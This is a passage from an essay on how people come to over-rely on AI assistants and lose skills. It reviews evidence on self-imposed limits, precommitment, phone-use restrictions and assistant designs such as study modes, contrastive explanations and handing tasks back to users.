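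The price was also unrelated to any loss of skill. A fee per request discourages useful questions as much as requests for finished answers, although programmers who asked about concepts learned far more than those who had AI write everything. In the chess experiment, help did the most harm in positions that were difficult but within the student's ability, so a sensible price would have depended on the position. For most work, nobody knows the right price. A displayed estimate, such as a note that a request will use up one of this week's practice opportunities, can be less precise, but it affects only people who care about the loss.

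### Rules for many tasks at once

The manager can also bracket broadly by making one decision that covers many emails. She could set aside everything that isn't urgent and decide on Monday morning which of 20 replies to delegate. With all 20 in front of her, she would at least see that she was about to delegate 18. The timing of choices, which Kudadjie-Gyamfi and Rachlin (1996) studied in *Temporal Patterning in Choice among Delayed Outcomes*, may matter here.

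She could go further and set a rule for a class of tasks, such as writing to clients herself and letting AI handle internal updates. No single message can violate a goal of delegating about 40% of her messages, but she can check each email against the rule. If internal updates make up about 40% of her messages, the rule also brings her close to the best mix in the invented example without any calculation.

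She could also choose her exceptions by what she wants to learn or keep. A percentage doesn't capture this, because twenty routine confirmations may teach her less than one difficult refusal. But the quality of her rule is limited by the information she had when she made it, and a rule can increase delegation, as the Claude Code users' standing permissions did.

Read and colleagues, who introduced the term "choice bracketing", argue that narrow brackets sometimes serve people better, because a daily limit can be easier to keep than a yearly one. Suppose the manager decides that 1,000 delegated emails a year would be about right. One more is only a thousandth of the total, and she can tell herself that she will make up for it later. If she instead allows herself four on each of 250 working days, the total is the same, but a fifth email in one day is plainly over the limit. Narrow brackets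 can therefore help people who tend to dismiss small excesses.

The manager needs a broad bracket to decide how much delegation is good for her, and a narrow one to notice when she exceeds that amount.

A daily limit has a drawback, since tasks don't arrive evenly. On a day with 30 urgent messages, delegating a fifth email may help her far more than delegating the first one on a quiet day, but a strict limit would still make her write it herself. A weekly limit of 20 would let her save some delegations for the busy day, but it would also make it easier to tell herself on Monday that she will write the rest of the week's email herself.

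## Does committing in advance limit reliance?

The manager can ignore a weekly allowance on a busy Monday. She could instead precommit by asking her IT department to block the assistant every morning, and she would find that block harder to get around.

### Taking away the comparison

Information can change the manager's behavior only if it changes how attractive delegating seems when an email arrives, which is difficult because AI's immediate advantage is real. In the invented example with a window of ten tasks, AI still beats her own work by 3.4 points when she uses it for four tasks in ten, which is about the best mix. A limit of four in ten would give her the benefit of that mix even if she didn't understand why it was better. But AI would still have the immediate advantage, so she would return to full delegation as soon as the limit ended.

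In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a temporary limit on delegation can be enough to preserve a learner's skill. The learner who started at 30% delegation and lost her skill would have kept it if she had been unable to delegate more than 30%. Once her skill passed the AI's skill of 0.5, she would have started to delegate less and no longer needed the limit. With an AI of skill 0.8, the same limit would have to be permanent, because her skill would settle at 0.54, below the AI's. Only a limit below about 11% would let her overtake that AI. So as assistants improve, a limit has to be stricter or permanent.

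### Personal rules

The psychiatrist George Ainslie (2015) notes that even pigeons and rats can learn to use a device whose only effect is to prevent their preferences from changing later. He thinks such devices have limited use in everyday life, and that people rely more on personal rules. Someone with a personal rule treats the present choice as a test case for how she will act in similar situations later.

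The hyperbolic discounting formula from Herrnstein's lotteries shows why this could work. Suppose the manager gets one difficult email a week. Delegating it is worth 6 to her immediately, while writing it herself is worth 10, but only four weeks later. With a k of 0.2 per week, the later 10 is worth 10/1.8, or about 5.6, today. So she delegates. But suppose she believes that she will treat the coming weeks' emails the same way as this one:

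| Weekly emails decided together | Value today of delegating all | Value today of writing all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 19.0 | 19.3 |
| 10 | 35.0 | 38.9 |

She chooses to write the emails herself when they are in larger groups because she is more patient about emails that are still weeks away. If she discounted at a steady rate, grouping the emails would not change her choice.

Adding up the emails isn't enough, however, because her most attractive plan is to delegate today's email and write the other nine, which is worth 39.3. She would find the same plan attractive again next week. The rule holds only if she expects an exception today to lead to more exceptions later. Ainslie compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a person cooperates with her later selves as long as she expects them to cooperate too.

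Rare exceptions need not weaken a rule. Ainslie discusses a story by the economist Richard Thaler, who imagined winning $300 in a football lottery and didn't want to invest it sensibly. Spending a rare windfall sets no precedent for spending one's salary. Similarly, the manager could delegate during a real emergency without weakening her rule. Making an exception for difficult customers would be riskier, because they write every week.

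Thaler and Hersh Shefrin proposed a different model of self-control in 1981. They described a person as an organization with a farsighted planner and a series of doers, each of whom cares only about the present. The planner can make a tempting option less attractive, for example through guilt, but this also makes the doer's life less pleasant. Or the planner can impose a rule that removes the option, as when an employer deducts a pension contribution from a worker's pay before she can spend it. A strict rule doesn't require willpower each time, but it can't adapt to unusual cases.

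On this view, the manager has different aims when she plans her week on Monday than when she faces an angry customer on Thursday. Ainslie objects that Thaler and Shefrin didn't explain what enforces the mental accounts that people use to control their spending. Someone who wants to spend more could label more of her income as windfalls. A private resolution about AI has the same weakness, but software or another person can enforce a block.

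### Who asks for a limit?

John explains in *When Commitment Fails* that commitment reduces flexibility, so people have a reason to pay for it only if they realize they will otherwise act against their own plans. If the manager hasn't noticed that her writing is getting slower, a block on the assistant is just a nuisance. If she considers the harm from each email negligible, she probably won't ask for a block either, though she may accept a limit once she sees the total harm. If she knows the total and expects to give in anyway, she has good reason to ask for a block.

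Demand for limits is therefore some evidence of why people delegate too much. The chess students who wanted no tips in future training look most like people who expected to give in. But demand can mislead in both directions. *Who Chooses Commitment?*, by Carrera, Royer and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,248 people that offered commitments to exercise more. Many accepted, and they went to the gym significantly more often. However, their decisions to accept also reflected mistaken beliefs and random error in how they valued the offer. On the other hand, someone who understands her problem perfectly may refuse a limit because she can't predict which emails will be urgent.

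A researcher could offer the same block to two groups of AI users, after telling only one group how much unaided performance had fallen among people like them. If more people in the informed group wanted the block, lack of awareness would be part of the problem. If demand were equally high in both groups, most users probably already knew about the decline.

### Deadlines people set themselves

For two decades, the best-known evidence on precommitment came from Ariely and Wertenbroch's *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002). They reported that students who set their own deadlines for three proofreading tasks did better than students with a single final deadline, but worse than those given evenly spaced deadlines by the experimenters. In a second study, of 99 professionals taking a university course, those with fixed deadlines got higher grades than those who chose their own.

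These results can no longer be used as evidence. The journal retracted the paper on September 2, 2026, after the research blog Data Colada found signs of tampering in the data from both studies, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). Wertenbroch, who says he never had the data, asked for the retraction and wrote that much or all of the data are false. Ariely also said the data can't be trusted, and that he wasn't sure how this had happened.

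By then, Hyndman and Bisin (2025) had repeated the proofreading study in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"*. They gave 124 people three weeks to find errors in three nonsensical texts, each containing 100 errors. Participants earned 20 cents for each error they found and lost $2 for each day they were late. One group could set its own deadlines, another had evenly spaced deadlines, and the third had only the final deadline.

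About 93% of the people who could set deadlines chose binding ones for the first two tasks, and 89% for the third. Yet the type of deadline had no significant effect on errors found, days late or earnings. The group with evenly spaced deadlines submitted the most work, but that was still only 52% of the tasks. A nearly identical experiment with 120 people a year earlier had produced virtually the same results.

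Deadlines can even make performance worse. Hyndman and Bisin describe an experiment by Burger and colleagues in which people earned $95 if they logged 75 hours of study in five weeks. Over 60% succeeded without intermediate deadlines, compared with about 40% of those who had to log roughly 12 hours in each of the first four weeks. An earlier study by Bisin and Hyndman also found worse performance with deadlines. They think people put off the work until the deadline was close, then found they had misjudged how hard it was.

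Wertenbroch argues that the demand for precommitment is fairly robust, and the replication supports that claim. But it also shows that people may want a commitment that doesn't help them. The deadline studies are a poor guide to whether a block on AI would work, because a deadline determines when someone works but leaves every tempting option in place. An earlier deadline could easily give the manager another reason to delegate.

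### Limits on phone use

Phone limits are a closer analogy, because they restrict a tempting option directly. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe an experiment they ran in 2020 and first published in 2022. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their phone use. The researchers let some of them, chosen at random, set a daily time limit for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, so people chose it before they faced the temptation.

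Of those who had this option, 89% set limits that were strict enough to matter. Over 12 weeks, they used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers for 22 minutes a day less than the control group, a drop of 16%. The drop was still 19 minutes in the last week, six weeks after the final survey. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks.

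The limits reduced use by less than participants had planned. If participants had kept strictly to them, the limits would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day. They fell short mainly because many people could extend a limit when they reached it, and did. About half of the time participants saved on these apps went to other apps on the phone. The manager could get around a limit just as easily by opening a different assistant in another tab.

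In a separate part of the experiment, Allcott and colleagues paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day during those weeks and was still 12 minutes a day lower six weeks after the payments ended. A temporary restriction can therefore weaken a habit, though most of the effect disappeared.

The phone results probably overstate what a limit on AI would achieve, partly because delegating less means more work, while using social media less frees up time. The researchers also guided participants through setting the limits, and they expect the effect would have been smaller if they had only offered the feature. Most phones and platforms already have such tools, but people rarely use them. Participants also consistently underestimated their future phone use, even after the researchers reminded them of their past use. The manager might likewise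 set too loose a limit, or none, because she expects to delegate less next month anyway.

Lower use does not show that a limit on AI has achieved its purpose. Giving people access to the phone limits reduced the compulsive use they reported but did not significantly improve their well-being. A limit on AI should improve how well people work over the following months, both with and without AI. If the manager delegates fewer emails to AI but also sends fewer overall, she gets no extra practice at writing them.

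The direct evidence from AI users is much weaker than the evidence from the phone experiment. A few staff at the cancer clinic made themselves work without AI now and then. This shows that some people set their own limits, but it doesn't show whether those limits preserve any skill. A trial to find out would have to offer self-set limits to a random half of a group of AI users, record the whole group's use of every assistant, and test everyone without AI some months later.

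### Limits on amount and rules about order

Allcott and colleagues describe a trade-off between commitment and flexibility. People may regret a limit they can't relax and abandon the tool altogether, but a limit that is too easy to relax hardly restricts them. In the experiment, some participants could extend a limit immediately, others had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and others couldn't extend it at all. The researchers are comparing these versions in a separate study. A short wait could help if the temptation passes quickly, since the person then decides about the near future instead of the present.

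A limit on the number of requests has the same flaw as a fee per request, because both apply equally to questions and requests for finished work. Once the manager reaches the limit, she also loses help with tasks she can't do herself, such as writing to a customer in Portuguese.

She could instead adopt a rule about order, such as writing her own draft before she asks for help. This rule gives her some practice on every email without ruling out any kind of help. It is also easy to check at the moment of choice, as Ainslie's account suggests a personal rule should be. But she loses much of the time AI would save her, which was her main reason for using it. On a busy day she might also evade the rule by typing two careless lines as her draft and having AI write the rest.

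Whether people attempt a task before or after using AI may not matter much by itself. Among the programmers who learned Trio, the two who asked questions after AI had written the code did far better on the quiz than the four who asked first and then left the coding to AI. This is weak evidence, but an attempt may help only if the person does the difficult part of the task at some point.

### When other people set no limits

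A limit is harder to keep when colleagues have none. If the rest of the manager's team answers customers within minutes, her own careful drafts may look like poor service.

Parents face a similar problem with smartphones, because a child without one may be left out. Parents who join the American campaign Wait Until 8th pledge not to give their child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, but the pledge takes effect only once ten families from the same school and grade have signed. Allcott and colleagues report that more than 145,000 families have joined. A team could make a similar agreement to write first drafts without AI, so that nobody has to be the only one working more slowly.

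Institutions can also impose limits on everyone. Laibson's *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (2018) discusses teachers who ban laptops from the classroom. He points out that if the only problem were distraction to other students, laptop users could sit together where nobody else would see their screens. A complete ban makes more sense if it also protects students from their own choices. Such a rule can help people who would never have asked for a limit, including those who haven't noticed any harm.

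By May 2026, at least 37 US states had restricted phones in schools. Allcott and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that such restrictions can improve students' well-being, academic performance or both. These studies compared schools or students but did not assign the restrictions at random. An AI ban also differs from a phone ban because it removes a tool that students might use for the work itself, rather than a distraction. An AI ban therefore makes most sense when the purpose of the work is practice, as in many school assignments.

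Employers have less reason to restrict AI, since part of the loss falls on their workers. But a modest rule might not take much time, even at the cancer clinic, where an administrator doubted that practice time could be justified. If staff planned one case in ten by hand, at the speed they had before AI, the average time saving would fall only from 15% to 13.5%. The saving would fall further if staff had already become slower, so the rule would take the least time if it were introduced before anyone had lost much skill.

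## Can the design of an assistant reduce overreliance?

Limiting AI use doesn't make delegating less tempting. An assistant's designers can make it less tempting, because they decide how much time and effort each way of using the assistant takes. The closest test of a design based on melioration comes from typing lessons.

### A signal for typists who look down

Touch typists find the keys by feel and keep their eyes on the text. After long training they reach 60 to 70 words a minute, compared with 30 to 40 for very experienced typists who look at the keys. Yet many people take a touch-typing course and then go back to looking at the keys. *Melioration and the Transition from Touch-Typing Training to Everyday Use* (Yechiam, Erev and colleagues, 2003) attributes this partly to melioration.

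People who have looked at the keys for years are at first much slower when they touch type. When the researchers asked experienced computer users to type without looking, their speed fell by about 90%. A touch-typing course narrows the gap, but most courses use random strings of letters. These slow down anyone who looks at the keys, because they are hard to remember and it is easy to lose one's place. After a short course, touch typing may be faster in the exercises but still slower for ordinary writing. Students who then use whichever method works better will stop practicing touch typing.

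As a remedy, the researchers flashed a small blue square on the screen for 0.4 seconds, every 20 seconds at first and later every 50. The typist had two seconds to press a certain key. If she missed the square, the screen went dark until she pressed another key. The dark screen was a minor nuisance that mostly affected people who were looking down.

Twenty-two students took a free course until they could touch-type a short test faster than they had originally typed it while looking at the keys. This took about eight hours on average. The researchers then divided them into two groups matched on initial speed and hours of training. Both groups typed their own homework for six hours, with instructions to keep touch typing, but only one group had the blue squares. The table shows their touch-typing speeds in words per minute.

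| Test | With squares | Without squares |
|---|---|---|
| End of the course | 20.8 | 21.5 |
| After six hours of homework | 30.3 | 27.1 |
| Two weeks later | 28.2 | 23.3 |
| Two weeks later, unfamiliar text | 15.3 | 13.4 |

Yechiam and colleagues report that the group with squares was about 25% ahead after the homework and 30% two weeks later, but these figures compare the groups' improvement since the course. In raw speed, the group led by 12% and then 21%. The effect was weaker on the unfamiliar text.

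The differences between students are more informative about melioration. Among those without squares, the students who had the most to lose by not looking improved the least during the homework phase (r = −0.63). This initial disadvantage had made no difference during the course, and it did no harm in the group with squares. Melioration predicts this pattern, but the analysis included only ten students per group, and the researchers only inferred from test scores that some students had gone back to looking.

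The students already wanted to learn touch typing and didn't need persuading of its benefits. The squares made looking at the keyboard more annoying at the moment of choice, but didn't prevent it as a cover would have. A student could keep choosing whatever worked better right now, and this would lead her to practice.

The researchers recommend keeping such a penalty until touch typing is faster for everyday text, after which people have an immediate reason to continue. The manager may never reach that point if she judges by speed. A temporary penalty would be enough only if she came to write better than the assistant and cared about the difference.

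### What a penalty should cost

The simplest way to penalize delegation is to make the user wait. In the invented example with a window of ten tasks, an immediate cost of 3.5 points per delegated task would lead the manager to the best mix, with AI on 37.5% of tasks. But if she really loses those points, her average is

6.56 − 0.375 × 3.5 ≈ 5.25

This is slightly better than the 5 points she gets from full delegation but worse than the 6 she would get without any AI, so delay alone is a wasteful remedy. The blue squares wasted less, because typists who kept their eyes on the screen could respond easily and avoid the penalty. An AI assistant could reduce the waste by asking for effort that is useful in itself, such as an attempt at the task.

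Huang and Vishnoi add three interventions to their model of skill and delegation. All three change how the learner's delegation responds to her results, but leave the skill equation unchanged.

The first adds a cost λ to AI use when the learner compares the AI with herself. It could represent self-control, a training goal or friction in the product. Delegation then grows or shrinks according to

(1 − θ)² − (1 − θa)² − λ

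so she treats the AI as if it were less skilled than it is. An AI of skill 0.8 has an expected loss of 0.04. With λ = 0.21, she responds to it as she would to an AI with a loss of 0.25, which means a skill of 0.5. At the default settings, a learner of skill 0.5 can then start with up to 33% delegation and still end up with full skill, compared with at most 11% before. But she also turns away from the AI while it is still better than she is, so her results suffer until she catches up.

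The second intervention makes the learner react more strongly when her own work turns out better than the AI's. She cuts back on delegation α times as fast, but increases it at the same speed as before. In numerical solutions with α = 2 and an AI skill of 0.5, the critical delegation level for a learner of skill 0.7 rises from 53% to about 63%. For a learner of skill 0.4 it stays at 24%, because her comparisons favor the AI, and the intervention only changes her reaction when they favor her own work. An assistant might have this effect if it pointed out when the user's own version was better, but it would do little for beginners.

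The third is a penalty that a teacher might impose on AI-generated work. If the teacher detects such work with probability q, its expected loss becomes

(1 − q)(1 − θa)² + q(1 − θa)

Even when detection is certain, this penalty gets weaker as AI improves. The learner treats an AI of skill 0.8 as if its skill were about 0.55, but an AI of skill 0.95 as if it were about 0.78. The penalty also lowers her actual results, whereas λ affects only her comparison.

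A designer can also try to change the skill equation so that each use of AI teaches the user more or harms her less. Most designs that researchers have tested on AI users aim to do this or to make users more critical of the AI's output.

### Answering before the AI does

An assistant can ask for the user's own answer before showing its own. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", features that make people think before they accept advice. These features significantly reduced overreliance, in the narrower sense of accepting wrong advice, compared with simply explaining the AI's recommendations. But people tended to like and trust a system less if it helped them perform better, and the features mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thought.

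More recent experiments suggest that the kind of thinking matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task along with the resulting draft. Some first had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and some had to do both. Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not make the task feel more demanding, though users found the what-if exercise more helpful. Doing both didn't help further and may have been worse.

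These experiments measured how people judged AI output, not whether they later worked better without it. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Kumar and colleagues that comes closer to measuring skill. AI explanations of math problems improved students' test performance most when the students had first tried the problems themselves.

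### Explaining the user's likely mistake

AI systems usually explain why their recommendation is good. In a contrastive explanation, the system explains why its recommendation is better than the answer the user would probably have given. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested whether such explanations help people learn.

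The researchers analyzed data from 628 people who chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional characters. One character was a retired 62-year-old woman who wanted more muscle and flexibility. The screen displayed a message that many people would choose resistance training for her, that the AI suggested Pilates, and that Pilates would do more for her flexibility. The researchers predicted the human answer from other people's choices. Everyone did five cases alone, then 14 in one of several conditions, then five more alone. The AI was right in about 71% of cases.

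| Condition | Correct during the 14 cases | Correct alone afterward | Wrong AI advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31% | 32% | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 39% | 58% |
| Contrastive explanation | 56% | 47% | 58% |
| Own answer first, then contrastive explanation | 57% | 43% | 59% |

People who received contrastive explanations were significantly better at the task afterwards than people who received ordinary ones, and they were not significantly less accurate while the AI was helping. The gain was modest, at eight percentage points, or less than half a case out of five. The final test came immediately after practice, so it doesn't show whether the learning lasts.

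Asking people to answer first made no significant difference to learning, accuracy or the acceptance of wrong advice, but it made them feel less competent, less autonomous and less connected to the AI. So the benefit of answering first may depend on what the user sees next. Perhaps answering first adds less when the explanation already addresses the user's likely mistake.

Contrastive explanations reduce the internality, because a user who follows the advice still learns something from it. They don't correct melioration, because they don't make delegating any less attractive. The user also has to read the explanation to learn from it, and the manager might not read it if she just wants to send an email and get on with her afternoon.

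### Help at the start or at the end

Zhi and colleagues varied when people could use AI. Their 393 participants read seven documents about a polluted water supply and wrote an essay on whether the city should accept the polluter's settlement offer. They had either 10 or 30 minutes. Depending on their group, they could use a chatbot with access to the documents for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

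The essay score in the table counts valid arguments, references to documents and judgments of the documents' reliability, minus errors. The recall score is the number of documents whose main idea people could later summarize from memory.

| AI available | Essay, 10 minutes | Essay, 30 minutes | Recall, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 |
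| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 |

Early AI help produced better essays than late help when people had 10 minutes, but worse essays when they had 30. *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?* (Pillay, 2026), an article in *Time* magazine, reported that early use made performance worse when people had enough time. This slightly overstates the result, because no two groups with 30 minutes differed significantly in their essay scores. However, there is firm evidence that the effect of when people get help depends on how much time they have, and people who had AI throughout remembered significantly less than people who never had it.

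Participants who lost the AI after the first third had 20 minutes to think for themselves, as much as those who got it at the end, but they made little use of that time. Compared with people who had only 10 minutes, they made on average just 0.3 more arguments that the AI hadn't already given them, while those with late access made 1.8 more. Late access also made essays less one-sided than no access. Some people who had argued only against the settlement added points in its favor after consulting the chatbot.

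An assistant that became available only after the user had done some work would therefore be a reasonable design for tasks with no urgent deadline. It could be the worst design when time is short, since late access produced the lowest scores under that condition. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between groups, so users probably wouldn't notice which timing suited them. The experiment covered only one task, so it can't show whether repeated late access preserves a skill.

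### Hints and learning modes

OpenAI introduced a study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025. It asks guiding questions and takes students through a problem step by step instead of giving them the answer, according to Campus Technology's *New ChatGPT Study Mode Guides Students Through Questions* (2025). Eight days later, Google released a similar mode for Gemini called Guided Learning. Both resemble the hint-giving tutor in the high-school trial by Bastani and colleagues.

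OpenAI tested study mode with more than 300 college students who were preparing for exams. Some used one of two versions of study mode, while a control group used ordinary online resources without AI. Tech Defused's *OpenAI launches framework to track how AI affects student learning over time* reports that students who used study mode scored about 15% higher than the control group in microeconomics. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* notes that they showed no such gain in neuroscience. No group used the standard chatbot, so we can't tell from the trial whether study mode's guiding questions caused the higher scores.

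Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the company's larger and longer trial in Sierra Leone. The trial had 1,763 students, and teachers in 48 mathematics classrooms were to use Guided Learning in half of their lessons for eight weeks. Guided Learning raised mathematics results by 0.26 standard deviations (p = 0.029), and 69% of students engaged with it. This is good evidence that the mode can help in lessons that a teacher has planned, but weaker evidence that it would help a student who is alone with her homework and could get the answer directly.

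*Beyond Access* (2026) compared guided AI with unrestricted AI in a university statistics course and found no consistent advantage for the guided group in assisted practice. On the last of three quizzes taken without help, the guided group scored 16 points higher than the unrestricted group and 23 points higher than students without AI. Only the 23-point difference was statistically significant, the quiz comparisons were exploratory, and the final exam was inconclusive. The assisted results alone would not have shown any benefit, and such results can also fail to show harm.

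An ordinary chatbot can also improve learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on an unaided test right afterward and 3.9 points higher a week later. They also enjoyed the task more. Most of those who used AI used it mainly as a tutor. The 9% who mostly had it do the work handed in better essays at first, but they had lost that advantage when they wrote essays alone a week later.

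The timetable may have contributed to this result. Students who finished early had to wait in the room until at least 50 minutes had passed, so AI couldn't get them out much sooner. This removed much of the immediate reward for delegating the whole essay, somewhat as the blue squares reduced the reward for looking at the keys. The students with AI spent as long on the task as the others and shifted some of their time from writing to reading and searching. The experiment had no group that could leave on finishing, so it can't show how much the timetable mattered. A school could easily try a similar schedule by setting a fixed period of study instead of an essay to hand in.

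### Giving tasks back to people

Hints and explanations suit people who are still learning, while people who already have a skill mainly need occasions to use it. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose that systems which divide work between AI and people should sometimes give people tasks that AI would otherwise do, purely to maintain their skills. For junior staff, they suggest tracking each person's progress, assigning tasks at the edge of that person's ability, and gradually reducing AI support.

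This changes the default, so that some emails arrive without a draft and the manager no longer has to choose the slower method each time. It could also direct practice to the tasks where practice is most useful, since the tasks that Tomašev and colleagues would give to juniors closely resemble the chess positions in which help did the most harm.

They do not test the proposal, and it is unclear how many tasks a system would have to return. In the invented example, a manager who delegates everything averages 5 points. If the assistant returned one task in ten, she would average 5.46, a gain about 30% as large as the best mix would give her. But in Huang and Vishnoi's model with default values, someone who does one task in ten herself ends up with a skill of only about 0.05. Whether occasional practice is enough depends on how fast the skill fades, which probably varies a good deal between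 skills.

Sam Gilbert, a cognition researcher at University College London, is more optimistic about such losses. He told Pillay that technology can distort people's incentives to do what is best for them, but he doubts that it changes their basic abilities. Maps, for example, gave people less reason to memorize routes, but people can still memorize them. If he is right about writing too, the manager might regain speed after writing a few returned emails.

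### Would people keep using such an assistant?

The students in the typing experiment had signed up for a course and the researchers paid them, but an AI user who is annoyed by a delay can open another assistant. Friction lowers one product's payoff but not its competitors', so under the melioration rule the user may switch and delegate as much as before. She may not even have to leave the product. According to Maginative's *Google Launches Guided Learning for Gemini, Joining the AI Tutor Arms Race*, students can easily switch from the learning modes back to direct answers.

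Satisfaction ratings could also lead a company to remove the features that reduce overreliance. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, how competent people felt did not correlate with how much they had learned, and people who enjoyed the task more accepted slightly more wrong advice. Ghosh and colleagues' participants preferred the less effective exercise. UMass Amherst's *One Class Used AI, One Didn't. Their Exam Scores Were the Same* describes a semester-long comparison of two sections of an economics course, in which structured AI use raised engagement and confidence but not exam scores.

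Some useful features don't annoy people, though. Contrastive explanations made users feel more autonomous than ordinary explanations did, as long as they didn't have to give their own answer first. A feature like this is more likely to survive competition than a delay is, because the user gives up nothing at the moment of choice.

Companies that sell assistants have mixed incentives to reduce overreliance. A company that charges per request loses revenue when customers do more of the work themselves. One that charges a flat subscription may save computing costs, but it needs customers to renew, and they notice speed more readily than a skill they have kept. Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI agents in a competitive market may skip expensive safety checks to win on price or speed. The same pressure could lead companies to remove practice for the user.

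Schools are a partial exception, because they want students to learn and can choose a product on that basis. This may help explain why two competitors released learning modes within eight days of each other. But an optional mode puts little of a seller's business at risk, since anyone who wants answers can turn it off. Building the same behavior into the ordinary assistant would be a larger commitment. OpenAI said in *Introducing study mode* that it planned to train the behavior into its main models once it had learned what works best.

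A design that helps beginners may get in the way of people who need it less. For example, guiding questions about how to decline an invitation would only delay a manager who has declined hundreds. In the typing experiment, the lines that Yechiam and colleagues fitted to their data suggest that the squares helped only students whose touch typing was initially at least 44% slower than their typing by sight. The others would have improved more without the squares, although this estimate rests on very few people.

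Tomašev and colleagues recommend letting routine, low-risk work go through smoothly and adding friction, such as a request for a justification or manual work, when the system is uncertain or the stakes are high. They also warn that people who get too many requests for review start to approve them without thinking. Friction based on risk protects the quality of today's work but may do little to preserve skill. Routine emails carry almost no risk, yet they could be most of the manager's writing practice. To preserve her writing skill, an assistant would have to track how recently she had written something similar.

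The experiments on AI designs mostly involved people who were learning something new, and most tested them within a day or a week. To find out whether a design protects an existing skill, researchers could give experienced staff an assistant that hands back a random tenth or third of their routine tasks for them to do themselves. After six months, the researchers could compare their unaided performance with that of colleagues whose assistant hands back none.
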